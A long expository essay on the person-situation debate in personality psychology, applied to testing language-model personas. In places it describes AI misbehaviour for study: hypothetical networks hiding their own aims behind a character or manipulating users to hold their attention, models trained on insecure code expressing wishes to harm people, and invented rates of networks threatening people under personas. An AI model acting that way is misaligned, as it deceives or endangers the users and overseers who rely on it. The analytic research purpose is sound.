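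Funder himself thought that the victory had left much undone. In 2001 he wrote that the field had few basic facts about how personality relates to behaviour. In 2009 he complained that many supposed studies of behaviour still correlated one questionnaire with another, and that the field might be setting itself up for "the assault of a second Mischel". Averaging also did not explain why the same person acts so differently from one situation to the next. Mischel (2004) looked for personality in that variation, as patterns of change across situations that stay stable for the individual.

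## The interactionist replies and if-then signatures

While trait psychologists defended averages, other psychologists objected to how both sides framed the dispute. These interactionists argued that behaviour depends on person and situation jointly, so the question of which explains more has no general answer. Kenneth Bowers made the argument in 1973, and Norman Endler and David Magnusson then built a research programme around it. In 1989 Lawrence Pervin wrote that most personality psychologists were now interactionists, as Krahé notes in *Personality and Social Psychology* (1992).

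### Bowers's objection

Bowers argued mainly against situationism, the view that circumstances control behaviour. According to Schneider (1982), in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, Bowers accused situationists of relying on the prestige of laboratory experiments, in which researchers adjust the conditions until behaviour changes. Effects produced this way don't show how much situations matter in ordinary life.

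Experimenters also decide who goes into which condition, whereas people outside the laboratory choose many of their own situations. A sociable woman goes to more parties than her shy brother and starts more conversations there, which makes the parties livelier. If she talks more than he does, the livelier surroundings explain part of the difference, but she chose them and partly created them. Bowers added that people perceive a situation through their own way of organising experience. Two guests at the same party may therefore face different situations, and no calculation can cleanly separate the guest's influence on behaviour from the party's.

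Endler and Magnusson also held that what matters about a situation is its meaning to the individual. They distinguished consistency from coherence. A man shows absolute consistency if he is equally talkative everywhere, and relative consistency if he keeps his rank among others while everyone's talkativeness changes. His behaviour can lack both kinds of consistency and still be coherent if it changes in a way that is characteristic of him and therefore predictable.

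### Why variance shares depend on the sample

Much of the interactionists' own evidence nevertheless came from comparing variance shares. A variance share is the fraction of the variation in a set of scores that is associated with one factor, such as persons or situations. Researchers also calculated a share for the **person-by-situation interaction**, which is what remains of a score after accounting for the person's general level and the situation's usual effect. If a generally talkative woman falls silent at parties, where most people talk more, her silence is part of the interaction.

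Endler and his colleagues usually measured these shares with questionnaires. One that Endler and Okada published in 1975 describes four kinds of situation, including physical danger and daily routine. For each kind, respondents rate nine reactions, such as perspiring or feeling tense, on a five-point scale. Violato (1988) reports in *Interactionism in Psychology and Education* that the interaction typically had a larger share in such studies than either persons or situations alone.

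Furnham and Jaspars pointed out in 1983 that researchers can largely determine the shares of variance in advance by choosing similar or varied persons, situations and reactions. The five children whose aggressive acts an observer counted in June and July are an example. In June, child A committed 2 acts a week with peers and 2 with adults, child C committed 6 and 5, and child E committed 10 and 1.

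Suppose the observer had sampled only C and E. Both average 5.5 acts, so differences between persons account for none of the variation. Their scores average 8 with peers and 3 with adults, each 2.5 away from the overall average of 5.5. Squaring 2.5 and counting it once for each of the four scores gives 25 for situations. C is 2 below the pair's average with peers and 2 above it with adults, and E is the reverse. The squares of these four distances add up to 16 for the interaction. Of the total of 41, situations account for 61% and the interaction for 39%.

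| Which records the observer uses | Persons | Situations | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C, with peers and with adults | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| C and E, with peers and with adults | 0% | 61% | 39% |
| All five children, with peers and with adults | 32% | 31% | 37% |
| All five children, with peers in June and in July | 90% | 0% | 10% |

No child behaves differently from one row to the next. An observer who picked A and C would conclude that personality accounts for almost everything, while one who picked C and E would conclude that it accounts for nothing. Replacing the contrast between peers and adults with two months among the same peers raises the share of persons from 32% to 90%. A researcher could also lower that share by adding a strong situation, one whose cues lead nearly everyone to behave the same way, as many ceremonies do. In an experiment on language models, replacing mild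 persona prompts with extreme ones would tend to raise the personas' share for the same reason.

The interaction column also mixes lasting patterns with passing moods and counting errors, because the observer has only one score for each child in each setting. The same problem affects a 1983 study by Miller and colleagues, described by Krahé, in which people disclosed personal matters to several partners. For intimate topics, speakers' general openness accounted for 14% of the variance and the particular pairing of speaker and listener for 86%, but the 86% included error. For less intimate topics, the figures were 39% and 60%.

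Violato dismissed the approach as little more than a truism, because a large interaction share does not predict how a particular person will behave. Endler himself admitted that the studies didn't explain why the share was large, and Mischel had made the same complaint in 1973. Answering it requires watching the same people repeatedly in the same kinds of situation to see whether each person's pattern recurs.

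### Five situations at a summer camp

Mischel, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright collected such data at a six-week residential summer camp that treated children aged 7 to 13 for behaviour problems, particularly aggression and poor self-regulation. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours (Mischel and Shoda, 1995, *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*).

Earlier researchers such as Newcomb had mostly defined situations by place or activity, like the dining hall or woodwork. The camp researchers wanted to define them by their meaning to the children, for example as teasing, which can happen in either setting.

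In a preliminary study, they asked children and staff to say everything they knew about particular campers, and recorded the answers. Speakers often qualified a description with a condition, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". When the researchers grouped these conditions by similarity, two features stood out: whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether the other person was an adult or a peer. They then chose five situations that covered the combinations and that observers could record as they happened:

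- a peer teases, provokes or threatens the child
- an adult warns the child
- an adult gives the child "time out", a temporary ban from the group's activity
- a peer makes a friendly approach
- an adult praises the child.

Most children are more aggressive when somebody teases them than when somebody praises them, and this common effect says nothing about any individual. To remove it, the researchers standardised the scores within each situation:

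$$z = \frac{x - M}{SD}$$

Here *x* is the child's rate of a behaviour in one situation, *M* is the average rate for all the children in that situation, and *SD* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely their rates vary around that average. A child's *z* is 0 if their rate is average for the situation and 1 if it is one standard deviation above average.

Suppose the children respond with verbal aggression to an average of 30% of teasing (SD 10 percentage points) and 2% of praise (SD 2 percentage points).

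| | Response to teasing | *z* | Response to praise | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First child | 40% | +1 | 4% | +1 |
| Second child | 20% | −1 | 6% | +2 |

The first child's aggression drops from 40% when teased to 4% when praised. Other children show a similar drop, so the first child's standardised profile is flat, with a score of +1 in both situations that reflects the child's high level of aggression. The second child is less aggressive than most when teased and more aggressive than most when praised. That contrast remains after standardising because the general effect of teasing and praise can't explain it.

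To test the classic prediction that the remaining highs and lows are noise, the researchers divided each child's encounters with each situation into two separate samples, drew up a profile from each, and correlated the two profiles. They used the usual formula for *r*, but the pairs of scores came from one child in five situations instead of many children in two situations. The formula subtracts the child's own average from every score, so the correlation reflects only the shape of the profile, and being aggressive everywhere does not raise it. The correlation can be calculated for a single child, but it still depends on the other children, whose scores supply the averages used in standardising.

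Child 9's verbal aggression averaged more than two standard deviations above the norm after adults' warnings, but was below average after a peer's friendly approach. This child's two profiles correlated .89. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the other children, after a peer's friendly approach and not particularly aggressive after a warning, and this child's profiles correlated .49.

These two children illustrate the method but prove little by themselves, because a correlation over five points is very unreliable. Even if the profiles were pure noise, about one child in five would reach .49 or more by luck, and about one in fifty would reach .89. The better evidence is the average over the whole sample, which Shoda, Mischel and Wright published in 1994 and Mischel and Shoda repeat:

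| Behaviour | All five situations | The three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
| Friendly, helpful talk | .19 | .20 |
| Physical aggression | Not calculated | .32 |

All four averages for the five situations were significantly above zero, which contradicts the prediction that the shape is only noise. The profiles might merely separate children who react badly to unpleasant encounters from those who react badly to pleasant ones, so the last column includes only teasing, warning and time out. Patterns of aggression and compliance were about as stable across these three situations as across all five, but the figures for whining and friendly talk were no longer significant. The researchers couldn't calculate a five-situation figure for physical aggression because only one child responded to praise with it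 all summer.

The averages are moderate, and individual children varied widely around them. The researchers also drew both samples from a single summer, so a stable reaction to warnings could partly be a reaction to one strict counsellor. The highest figures are for aggression and compliance, the kinds of behaviour that had brought many of these children to the programme. The study is good evidence that signatures exist, but weaker evidence that they are equally strong in adults without such problems.

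Stable signatures also help explain the low correlations that started the debate. A boy who is among the most aggressive when adults warn him and among the least when peers approach him changes rank between the two situations, so the more such children a sample contains, the lower its cross-situational consistency. Mischel and Shoda compare averaging over situations to describing the weather by climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but it does not explain why the weather changes or help much with forecasting tomorrow's.

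### How a fixed organisation produces level and shape

Mischel and Shoda proposed the cognitive-affective personality system (CAPS) to explain how one personality could produce both a stable level and a stable shape. In this model, a personality is a network of thoughts and feelings with five kinds of unit: ways of interpreting people and events, expectations and beliefs, emotions, goals and values, and skills and plans for acting.

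Particular features of a situation activate some of these units, which then activate or inhibit others until the person acts. Mischel and Shoda give the example of a patient waiting for the results of medical tests. She notices signs of danger and interprets them as a threat to her health, which makes her anxious. Because she is anxious, she looks for more signs of danger, and these strengthen the sense of threat. She also comes to believe that she can't control what happens, and together these reactions set off defensive behaviour. A different patient might notice the same signs but connect them with a plan to question the doctor.

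People differ in how easily each unit becomes active and in how the units are connected. Different units are active from moment to moment, but the connections stay roughly the same unless the person learns something new, develops or undergoes a biochemical change. In this model, a stable personality therefore normally produces changing behaviour.

An example adapted from Mischel and Shoda, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Each time people ignore one woman, her irritation rises by 2 points, but she doesn't mind when they tell her personal stories. A man's irritation rises by 2 points with each story, but he is happy to be left alone. A third person dislikes both equally. In a quiet office, colleagues ignore each of them three times a day and tell them one story. At a busy reception desk, people ignore them once and tell them three stories.

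| | Irritation in the quiet office | Irritation at the reception desk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes being ignored | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Dislikes personal stories | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Dislikes both | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The first two people have the same average but opposite profile shapes. The third has a flat, high profile, and most acquaintances would call this person irritable. Yet none of the three has a general tendency to be irritable; they only react in particular ways to particular events. The same connections between events and reactions that produce a stable shape can therefore also produce a stable level.

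Mischel and Shoda tested the idea in a computer simulation of 100 people, each with a fixed set of connections, in 15 situations. The average profile stability was .66, and 90 of the 100 had values above .20. The simulated people also differed in their overall levels, although the program contained no unit for a general disposition.

The figure of .66 depends on how much randomness the researchers built into the simulation, as they acknowledge, so it isn't evidence about real people. The simulation shows that such a system could produce both kinds of stability, but it doesn't rule out a simpler account in which each person has a general trait plus a separate habit for each kind of situation.

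The two accounts differ in what they predict when a person enters a new situation. Suppose a woman gets upset when her partner reads at dinner. If this is just a habit, it implies nothing about other occasions. If she gets upset because she interprets inattention as rejection, she should also react when he looks at his phone or talks to someone else at a party. CAPS can make such predictions only if the researcher identifies the important feature beforehand, because someone who names it after seeing the behaviour can make the model fit almost anything. The camp researchers identified the features first, by collecting descriptions of the children before choosing their five situations.

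### Stability near .80 for levels and .30 for signatures

Funder accepts that everyone's behaviour varies with the situation and that each person's exact pattern is unique, but he doubts that the patterns are reliable enough to be of much use. Some of the variation within a person is error, and a signature is what remains after the researcher removes the person's general level. Funder thinks this is probably why psychologists have found person-by-situation interactions so hard to replicate.

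Funder cites a 2008 study by Fournier, Moskowitz and Zuroff, who analysed both general dispositions and signatures in people's behaviour across contexts. The stability of dispositions was around .80 for every dimension, compared with about .30 for signatures. Funder notes that the .30 figure is familiar, since it is the top of the range Mischel had given for the personality coefficient.

The joke is weaker as an argument, because Mischel's .30 was a correlation between a questionnaire and some other behaviour, while this .30 is a correlation between a signature and its own repetition. The second is the more serious limitation because, under the usual assumptions about measurement error, a measure that correlates .30 with its own repetition can't be expected to correlate more than about .55 (the square root of .30) with anything else. For a stability of .80, the limit is about .89.

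The comparison nevertheless favours levels over signatures, so the gap between .80 and .30 exaggerates the difference between them. Suppose a psychologist measures people's sociability at work and at home. Each measure correlates .80 with itself a month later, and the work and home measures correlate .70 with each other, whether taken in the same month or a month apart. People's average across the two settings will then correlate .88 with their average a month later. The difference between their two scores, which is the simplest signature, will correlate only .33 with the difference a month later.

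Both figures come from the same four sets of scores. Subtraction removes most of what work and home sociability have in common but keeps the errors in both. If work and home sociability correlated only .10, the difference would be much more stable, at .78, and the average would be slightly less stable, at .82. A stability of .30 may therefore mean that people's patterns are weak, or that the researchers recorded too few occasions to measure them well. By the Spearman-Brown formula, four times as many observations of each person would raise .30 to about .63.

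Fournier and colleagues' figure is also close to the results from the camp, where the four stabilities over all five situations average .34. The people and measures were different, so the agreement is only rough, but it lowers the chance that the camp's result was peculiar to one group of troubled children.

Funder also asks whether signatures matter. He wants the kind of evidence that already exists for traits, showing where the patterns come from and how they are important. Mischel can point to the college students who considered themselves consistently conscientious and whose profiles recurred, which suggests that signatures shape how people see themselves. This finding doesn't show that signatures predict outcomes such as divorce or being fired.

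Zuroff (2021), in *Beyond trait models of self-criticism and self-compassion*, applies the idea of signatures to two qualities that researchers study as sources of risk and resilience and typically treat as broad traits. Zuroff instead measured them in eight domains of the self, and separated each person's average level from the usual effect of each domain and from the person's own pattern across domains. This approach can represent someone who is harshly self-critical in one domain but forgiving in another. Domains of the self are not external situations, though, so the design extends the idea of a signature without repeating the camp study's test of observed behaviour.

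### Traits as distributions of momentary states

In 2001 William Fleeson proposed a different way to include variation in the description of a person, which was to treat a trait as a distribution of states. A state is how a person is at a particular moment, such as how sociable they are. Funder explains that the description then includes the person's average, how widely the states spread around it, and whether the distribution is skewed to one side. A woman who is usually reserved but occasionally very sociable has a skewed distribution, which you couldn't tell from her average alone.

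Distributions show how people can vary so much and still differ reliably. Suppose Tom's sociability averages 3.5 on a seven-point scale and Ana's averages 4.5, and both have bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 1.2. If an observer picks a random moment from each of their lives, Tom will be more sociable than Ana about 28% of the time. If the observer averages fifty unrelated moments for each, Tom's average will almost never be higher.

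However, a distribution does not show when each state occurs. A child who commits 10 aggressive acts a week with peers and 1 with adults has the same distribution of weekly scores as a child who commits 1 with peers and 10 with adults, but the two children have opposite if-then signatures.

Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme later developed the idea into Whole Trait Theory, which adds an explanation of the states in terms of processes such as how people interpret a situation and what they are trying to achieve, much as CAPS does. On this view, an extravert may be someone who often has goals that talking to people serves. The theory keeps the broad trait as a description of how someone acts over time, and uses the kind of processes Mischel proposed to explain why the same person is outgoing at lunch and silent an hour later.

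## Is a prompted character a situation or a person?

Before applying psychology's methods to language models, a researcher has to decide what counts as the person and what counts as the situation, and published studies disagree. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, the system prompt specifies the persona, and the user's question is the situation in which the persona can show. *PTCBENCH* (2026), a test of how stable models' personality scores are, likewise uses one slot in its prompts for an "internal personality" and another for a place and a life event. But Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, look for the person in patterns of internal network activity that go with traits such as agreeableness.

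Treating a prompted character as a situation or as a person can reverse the interpretation of a result. Suppose a network gives cautious advice as a pirate, a librarian and a ruthless heiress. If the network is the person, one individual has behaved consistently in three situations, which suggests a trait. If each character is a person, three different individuals have behaved alike in the same situation, and a psychologist would normally attribute their behavior to the situation.

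### The network as the person

On one reading, the network is the person and the prompted character is a situation. Traits have to last, and the network persists across conversations, while the character exists only as long as its description is in the text. The network also receives the persona prompt as tokens, just as it receives the task. On this reading, a network playing a pirate is like an accountant who talks differently at a costume party but has the same traits afterward.

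Some habits carry over from one role to the next. *Speaker Verification in Agent-Generated Conversations* (2024) compared lines that models wrote for various roles with the real speakers' own lines. Some models' lines for two different roles resembled each other more than they resembled the real speakers' lines. This was true even of CharacterLLM, a model fine-tuned for role-play. These are old models, though, and a consistent style across roles is weaker evidence of a person than a consistent preference would be.

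Marks and colleagues found something closer to a preference. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which the user flips a coin to choose the next task, cut off just before the result. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, which Claude tends to like, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The network continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and sides, it consistently favoured the result that led to the more agreeable task. Before post-training, the same network usually gave that result a probability near 50%.

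The network was writing the user's words at that point, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text that wasn't the Assistant's. That could mean the network itself has acquired the preferences. Marks and colleagues point out that the Assistant's traits might instead leak into whatever the network writes, in which case the preferences still belong to a character.

The main difficulty with treating the prompt as a situation is that a persona prompt can supply a childhood, values and grudges, which an ordinary situation such as a party doesn't give a person. In Mischel and Shoda's cognitive-affective model, a situation activates connections between thoughts and feelings that the person already has, while a persona prompt seems to supply some of the connections as well. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, also report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the view that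 the model is the individual, partly because its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no coherent description fits it.

### The character as the person

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) is an early statement of the opposite view. It is mainly about networks before post-training, which simply continue text. After a description of a character and a question, the most plausible continuation is the answer that character would give. Shanahan and his coauthors therefore attribute beliefs and goals to the character and none to the network itself. They hold that there is no authentic voice underneath, only "role-play all the way down", so a user who provokes a chatbot into making threats has found another role it can play.

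The best argument for this reading is that it helps with prediction. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the network's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. A reader can predict this from David's ambitions, and knowing which company trained the network would hardly help. Marks and colleagues also treat the Assistant as a character whose traits largely explain what a chatbot does.

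They are less sure that the network adds nothing, and they describe several possibilities. The last column below shows how each applies to a persona-invariance test.

| View of the network | Where goals come from | What might persist across characters |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters | General rules, such as a filter on sexual content |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that chooses between them | A bias in which character appears |
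| Actor | Another human-like persona behind the character | The actor's own aims, if the actor lets them show |
| "Shoggoth", an alien creature behind a mask | The network itself | The network's aims, which may be unlike any human's |

Marks and colleagues illustrate the actor view with an actor who, while playing Hamlet, has the character call for higher pay for actors. A faithful actor would keep such aims out of the part, so an audience couldn't detect them. For the router view, they imagine a network trained to keep users engaged, which switches characters until one holds the user's attention, though none of the characters needs to have that goal. Marks and colleagues don't think current evidence strongly favours any of these views, although the poor coherence of networks outside chat counts against the extreme version of the shoggoth view.

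Behavior that persists across characters may also reflect a limitation of the network. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. When every character a network plays makes the same arithmetic mistake, a lack of ability is the more likely explanation, and the mistake is weak evidence about anyone's personality.

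### Characters as recurring states

Beckmann and Butlin argue that some characters are more than passing performances. They define a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that observers can recognise when it returns and interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs and values. The evidence comes from activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text. Researchers can make the network's answers more malicious or more flattering on many unrelated topics by shifting these numbers in a particular direction.

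Lu and colleagues had three language models play 275 roles and recorded the average activations for each role. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and nineteen in Llama 3.3 70B. Many of the differences between a ghost, a librarian and a demon are therefore differences of degree along a few shared dimensions.

Beckmann and Butlin then tested whether such a state helps to maintain a character through a conversation. They started from a dialogue that had led Qwen 3 32B to take on a character that describes itself as conscious, which Chalmers calls Aura. They left the text unchanged but altered the stored activations from the network's earlier turns, moving them by about 15% along the direction that separates the assistant from other roles. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unaltered network described itself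 as a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the altered one described itself as a language model every time. On twelve other questions, the average score for Aura-like answers fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. The experiment was small and covered one network, but neither the weights nor the text changed, so the change in the stored state must have caused the difference.

Zhang, Wang and Su's results also fit this reading. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they found an internal feature that was active in 347 of 500 descriptions of conscientious reactions and in 31 of 500 descriptions of the opposite reactions to the same situations. After they reworded the descriptions, the counts were 349 and 20. When they turned the features they had selected for each trait up or down, the model's advice moved towards one end of that trait or the other across a separate set of situations. The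 same network can therefore express either end of a trait, depending on its state.

If characters are recurring states, dispositions can exist at two levels. Each state has its own typical behaviour, and each network has its own set of states, some of which it enters more easily than others. Beckmann and Butlin describe two ways to count individuals. One treats each stretch of a conversation in a single state as a separate mind. The other treats a character such as Aura as the same individual whenever the network returns to that state, in any conversation. Only the second lets a psychologist observe the same individual again a month later, but that individual keeps no memories between conversations.

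A persona could also be described as a personality rather than a person. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his brain. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but most accounts treat him as one man whose character changed. Beckmann and Butlin consider this view coherent but optional, because bodily continuity matters less for software that may process one conversation on several machines.

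In *Personas Are Not People*, a study of simulated populations, Harry and Feng (2026) treat identity as a state that a situation brings out, so the same woman acts as an employee in a meeting and as a friend at dinner. They compared three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users with simulations of those users by Claude Haiku 4.5. Stable differences between people accounted for about 1% of the variation in personality scores among the real users, but 91% among simulated users with fixed personas. When the researchers instead selected an identity state for each context, the figure was 28%.

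The people in this study are the Reddit users, so it supports the recurring-states reading of networks only by analogy. The 1% is surprisingly low compared with the 31% to 55% in the diary research on older adults. Noise in the single-post scores lowers the figure, and the simulated users gave ratings instead of writing posts. Even so, the 91% suggests that a character with a fixed description can fit classic trait theory better than real people do.

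The main weakness of the recurring-states reading is that it's unclear how many such states there are. Beckmann and Butlin find only partial evidence for three: the assistant, a malicious persona and Aura. They regard many other roles as shallow. They cite work by Berczi and Kim in which an assistant asked to play Voldemort still refused harmful requests, but a network in which the researchers had induced the character more deeply did not. The pirate, the librarian and the heiress may therefore all be the assistant playing a role. If so, the caution they share is evidence about the assistant, and testing fifty more such roles wouldn't extend that evidence to the network's other states.

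### Strong and weak prompts

A tester who treats persona prompts as situations also has to consider how strong they are. Mischel argued in 1973 that a situation is strong if it leads everyone to interpret events the same way and expect the same response, and if everyone has a reason to respond that way and the skill to do it. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, so stopping there doesn't reveal who is reckless. An amber light leaves more choice, and daring drivers tend to speed up. Similarly, Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio found in 2009 that conscientiousness predicted job performance better in occupations that constrained people less.

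On a task that measures risk-taking, a prompt to be "deeply" risk-seeking and bold almost dictates the response, much as a red light makes drivers stop. A prompt to be a librarian leaves the response more open. A prompt's strength depends on the behaviour being measured as well as the wording, since a pirate prompt largely dictates a model's vocabulary but hardly affects which savings account it recommends.

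The formula for combining a persona with a network's own tendencies shows how a strong prompt hides differences between networks. Suppose a cautious network threatens someone 10% of the time without a persona, and a bolder one 50% of the time.

| How strongly the persona favours threatening over waiting | Cautious network threatens | Bolder network threatens | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
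| 50 to 50 | 10% | 50% | 40 |
| 80 to 20 | 31% | 80% | 49 |
| 95 to 5 | 68% | 95% | 27 |
| 99 to 1 | 92% | 99% | 7 |
| 99.9 to 0.1 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 0.8 |

In every row, the odds that the bolder network threatens are nine times those of the cautious one. But in the last row, a tester who ran each network twenty times would probably see twenty threats from both and conclude that the networks are alike. The gap in how often they threaten is widest under the 80-to-20 persona, which pushes the cautious network moderately against its tendency. The most neutral prompt is therefore not always the best one for comparing networks.

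A strong prompt is very informative when the character doesn't follow it. Almost everyone leaves a burning building, so a person who stays at her desk stands out. Isolde's retreat in *ANIMASK* is similarly interesting because her description called for force. When a character does follow a strong prompt, the tester has mainly confirmed that the prompt worked.

Acting involves the same problem. An audience watching a man play Macbeth can conclude that he learns his lines and shows up to perform, but not that he is violent. To learn more about him, they would have to look at what Shakespeare left open, such as where the actor pauses or how he treats a colleague who forgets a cue. Similarly, when a network threatens people because its prompt describes a bully, its behavior shows that it follows persona prompts, which is itself a disposition on which networks may differ.

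Training experiments support this distinction between ordered and spontaneous behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe networks that began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations after being trained to write insecure code that nobody requested. This didn't happen when users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

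### Why no prompt gives a character-free baseline

Without a persona prompt, a language model still answers as its default assistant character, so its results can't serve as a character-free baseline to subtract from the others. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had a small Llama model answer as eight deceptive characters, seven honest ones and its default self. When they mapped the activations, the default lay close to the honest characters. At least in the two small models they studied, the default was one more position on the same map as the other characters.

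Asking the network to be itself doesn't remove the character either. When *PTCBENCH* leaves the personality unspecified, its prompt begins "Be yourself and consider the context of a personality test." This still asks the network to portray somebody, and a network trained as an assistant can readily portray that assistant.

A tester can go further and remove the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without that format, it continued the sentence with the kind of code found at the end of a programmer's notebook file instead of writing a poem. The assistant had disappeared, but the network was now imitating a different source of text. The coin-flip result also suggests that the assistant's preferences can persist outside its own turns. Using the network from before post-training removes those preferences, but its behaviour then depends on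 whichever author or character the text implies.

Averaging over many characters gives a usable reference point, but it depends on which characters are in the sample. Mahadik and Skapars subtracted the average of all their personas before drawing the map. If they had replaced the eight deceptive characters with honest ones, the average would have moved towards the default assistant.

Psychologists face a milder version of this problem, since nobody has ever observed a person outside of any situation. The summer-camp researchers handled it by comparing each child with the average child in the same situation. A tester can likewise compare networks under the same prompt, and can include the default as one of the conditions without claiming that it shows the network without any character.

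### What identical restarts add

A tester can restart a network from the same text a thousand times, whereas a psychologist who sees a boy hit a friend can't return him to the moment before to see whether he would do it again. Beckmann and Butlin explain that a tester can even recover the network's internal state in the middle of a conversation, because processing the same transcript with the same weights reproduces nearly identical activations. Testers can therefore measure how much behaviour varies by chance at one fixed moment. In human data, that variation is mixed with the effects of changes in mood and circumstances.

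Regenerating a reply also shows that a prompt may not specify a single character. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with twenty questions, in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. They argue that characters work the same way, with each new line ruling out some of the characters that fitted the conversation so far.

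Suppose a librarian character waits in 70 of 100 separate runs of the same prompt. The prompt may describe one librarian who waits 70% of the time, or it may produce a cautious librarian in 70 runs and a bold one in 30. To tell these apart, the tester could add a second, similar decision to each run. The two choices should match in 58% of runs (0.7² + 0.3²) if each is an independent draw, and in all of them if each run has its own consistent librarian. A high match rate would still be ambiguous, because the first choice is now part of the text and models tend to stay consistent with earlier text.

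For the same reason, a thousand restarts measure behavior at one moment very precisely, but they don't measure temporal stability. That requires the same kind of situation to recur with different details, as it does in a person's life.

### Inferences that hold on every reading

Some conclusions hold whether the network or the character counts as the person. If one network does the same task under two persona prompts and behaves differently over enough runs, the change of prompt caused the difference. Any difference between two networks under identical prompts and settings comes from the networks.

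| Finding | The network is the person | The character is the person | Characters are recurring states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompts, one network, different behaviour | One individual in two situations | Two individuals | Two states, or two roles within one state |
| Two networks, one prompt, different behaviour | Two individuals | Two performers, or two versions of the character | Two repertoires of states |
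| One network, many prompts, same behaviour | A possible trait | A shared situation, or the performer's influence | A state that persists beneath the roles |

On all three readings, a tester who has sampled enough tasks of one kind can also safely use past behaviour to predict how the same network will behave with the same prompt on that kind of task. The last row of the table is different because calling persistence across prompts a trait of the network assumes that the network is the person.

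A tester can avoid that assumption by reporting what changed. Suppose that replacing one network with another lowers the rate of threats from 30% to 10% over forty personas and the same set of disputes. A company choosing between the two networks for those uses can act on this result without deciding whether the threats came from the network or the characters.

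## What psychology's criteria become when personas replace situations

Psychologists test for a trait by checking whether people keep their rank order when the situation changes. A tester can do the same with networks by treating each network as a person and each persona prompt as a situation. This is an analogy rather than an established method, because psychologists developed these criteria for people. The scores in the three cases below are invented, and the conclusions follow from arithmetic rather than experiments.

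| Criterion for people | Counterpart for networks |
|---|---|
| People keep their rank order from one situation to another | Networks keep their rank order from one persona to another |
| A person's behaviour repeats when the situation recurs | A network's behaviour repeats on fresh runs with the same persona |
| A person's profile across situations is distinctive and recurs | A network's profile across personas is distinctive and recurs |

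In each case, a tester scores how cautiously a network acts, from 0 (reckless) to 10 (very cautious), while it plays a librarian, an accountant, a sailor and an heiress.

### Case 1: every score moves but the order stays

| Network | Librarian | Accountant | Sailor | Heiress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each network scores four points lower as the heiress than as the librarian. But A always scores highest and C lowest, and the correlation between the networks' scores under any two personas is 1. Someone who tests only A will correctly conclude that its caution depends heavily on the persona, even though comparing all three networks shows that A is consistently the most cautious. Differences between networks account for 52% of the variation in scores, and differences between personas account for the other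 48%.

The scores therefore show relative invariance, because the networks keep their order, but not absolute invariance, because the scores change. Generalisability theory, a statistical method that divides the variation in scores among the features of a test, has a coefficient for each. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives them as

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_\delta} \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_\Delta}$$

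In that study, σ²ₚ is the variance between patients, which in a persona test would be the variance between networks. The error term in the relative coefficient, Eρ², includes only variation that changes the differences between networks. The error term in the absolute coefficient, Φ, also includes shifts that affect every network equally.

In case 1, the variance between networks is 4, the variance between personas is about 3.3, and there is no interaction. For a test with one persona, the relative coefficient is 4/4 = 1 and the absolute coefficient is 4/7.3, or about .55. A tester can use any of the four personas to find the most cautious network, but A's caution score on the ten-point scale will be different for each persona.

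### Case 2: equal averages and opposite shapes

| Network | Librarian | Accountant | Sailor | Heiress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The two networks are equally cautious on average, and their combined average is the same under every persona. All the variation in caution comes from the interaction between network and persona.

A tester who reports only the average over both networks will find a score of 5 under every persona. This looks like perfect invariance, even though each network's score changes by four points. Psychologists have made the same mistake with people. Krahé notes that they typically test absolute consistency by checking whether group averages stay the same across situations, which doesn't show whether any individual's score stays the same.

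The profiles of D and E count as signatures only if they recur. Suppose D scores 6, 4, 7 and 2 on a new batch of runs, and E scores 4, 6, 3 and 8. D's original and new profiles correlate at .91, which suggests a signature. If D had scored 5, 6, 4 and 5, the correlation would be −.71, and the original pattern would probably have been due to chance.

Four personas are too few to rule out chance. If the scores were normally distributed noise, two batches would correlate at .80 or higher one time in ten with four personas, but only about three times in a thousand with ten.

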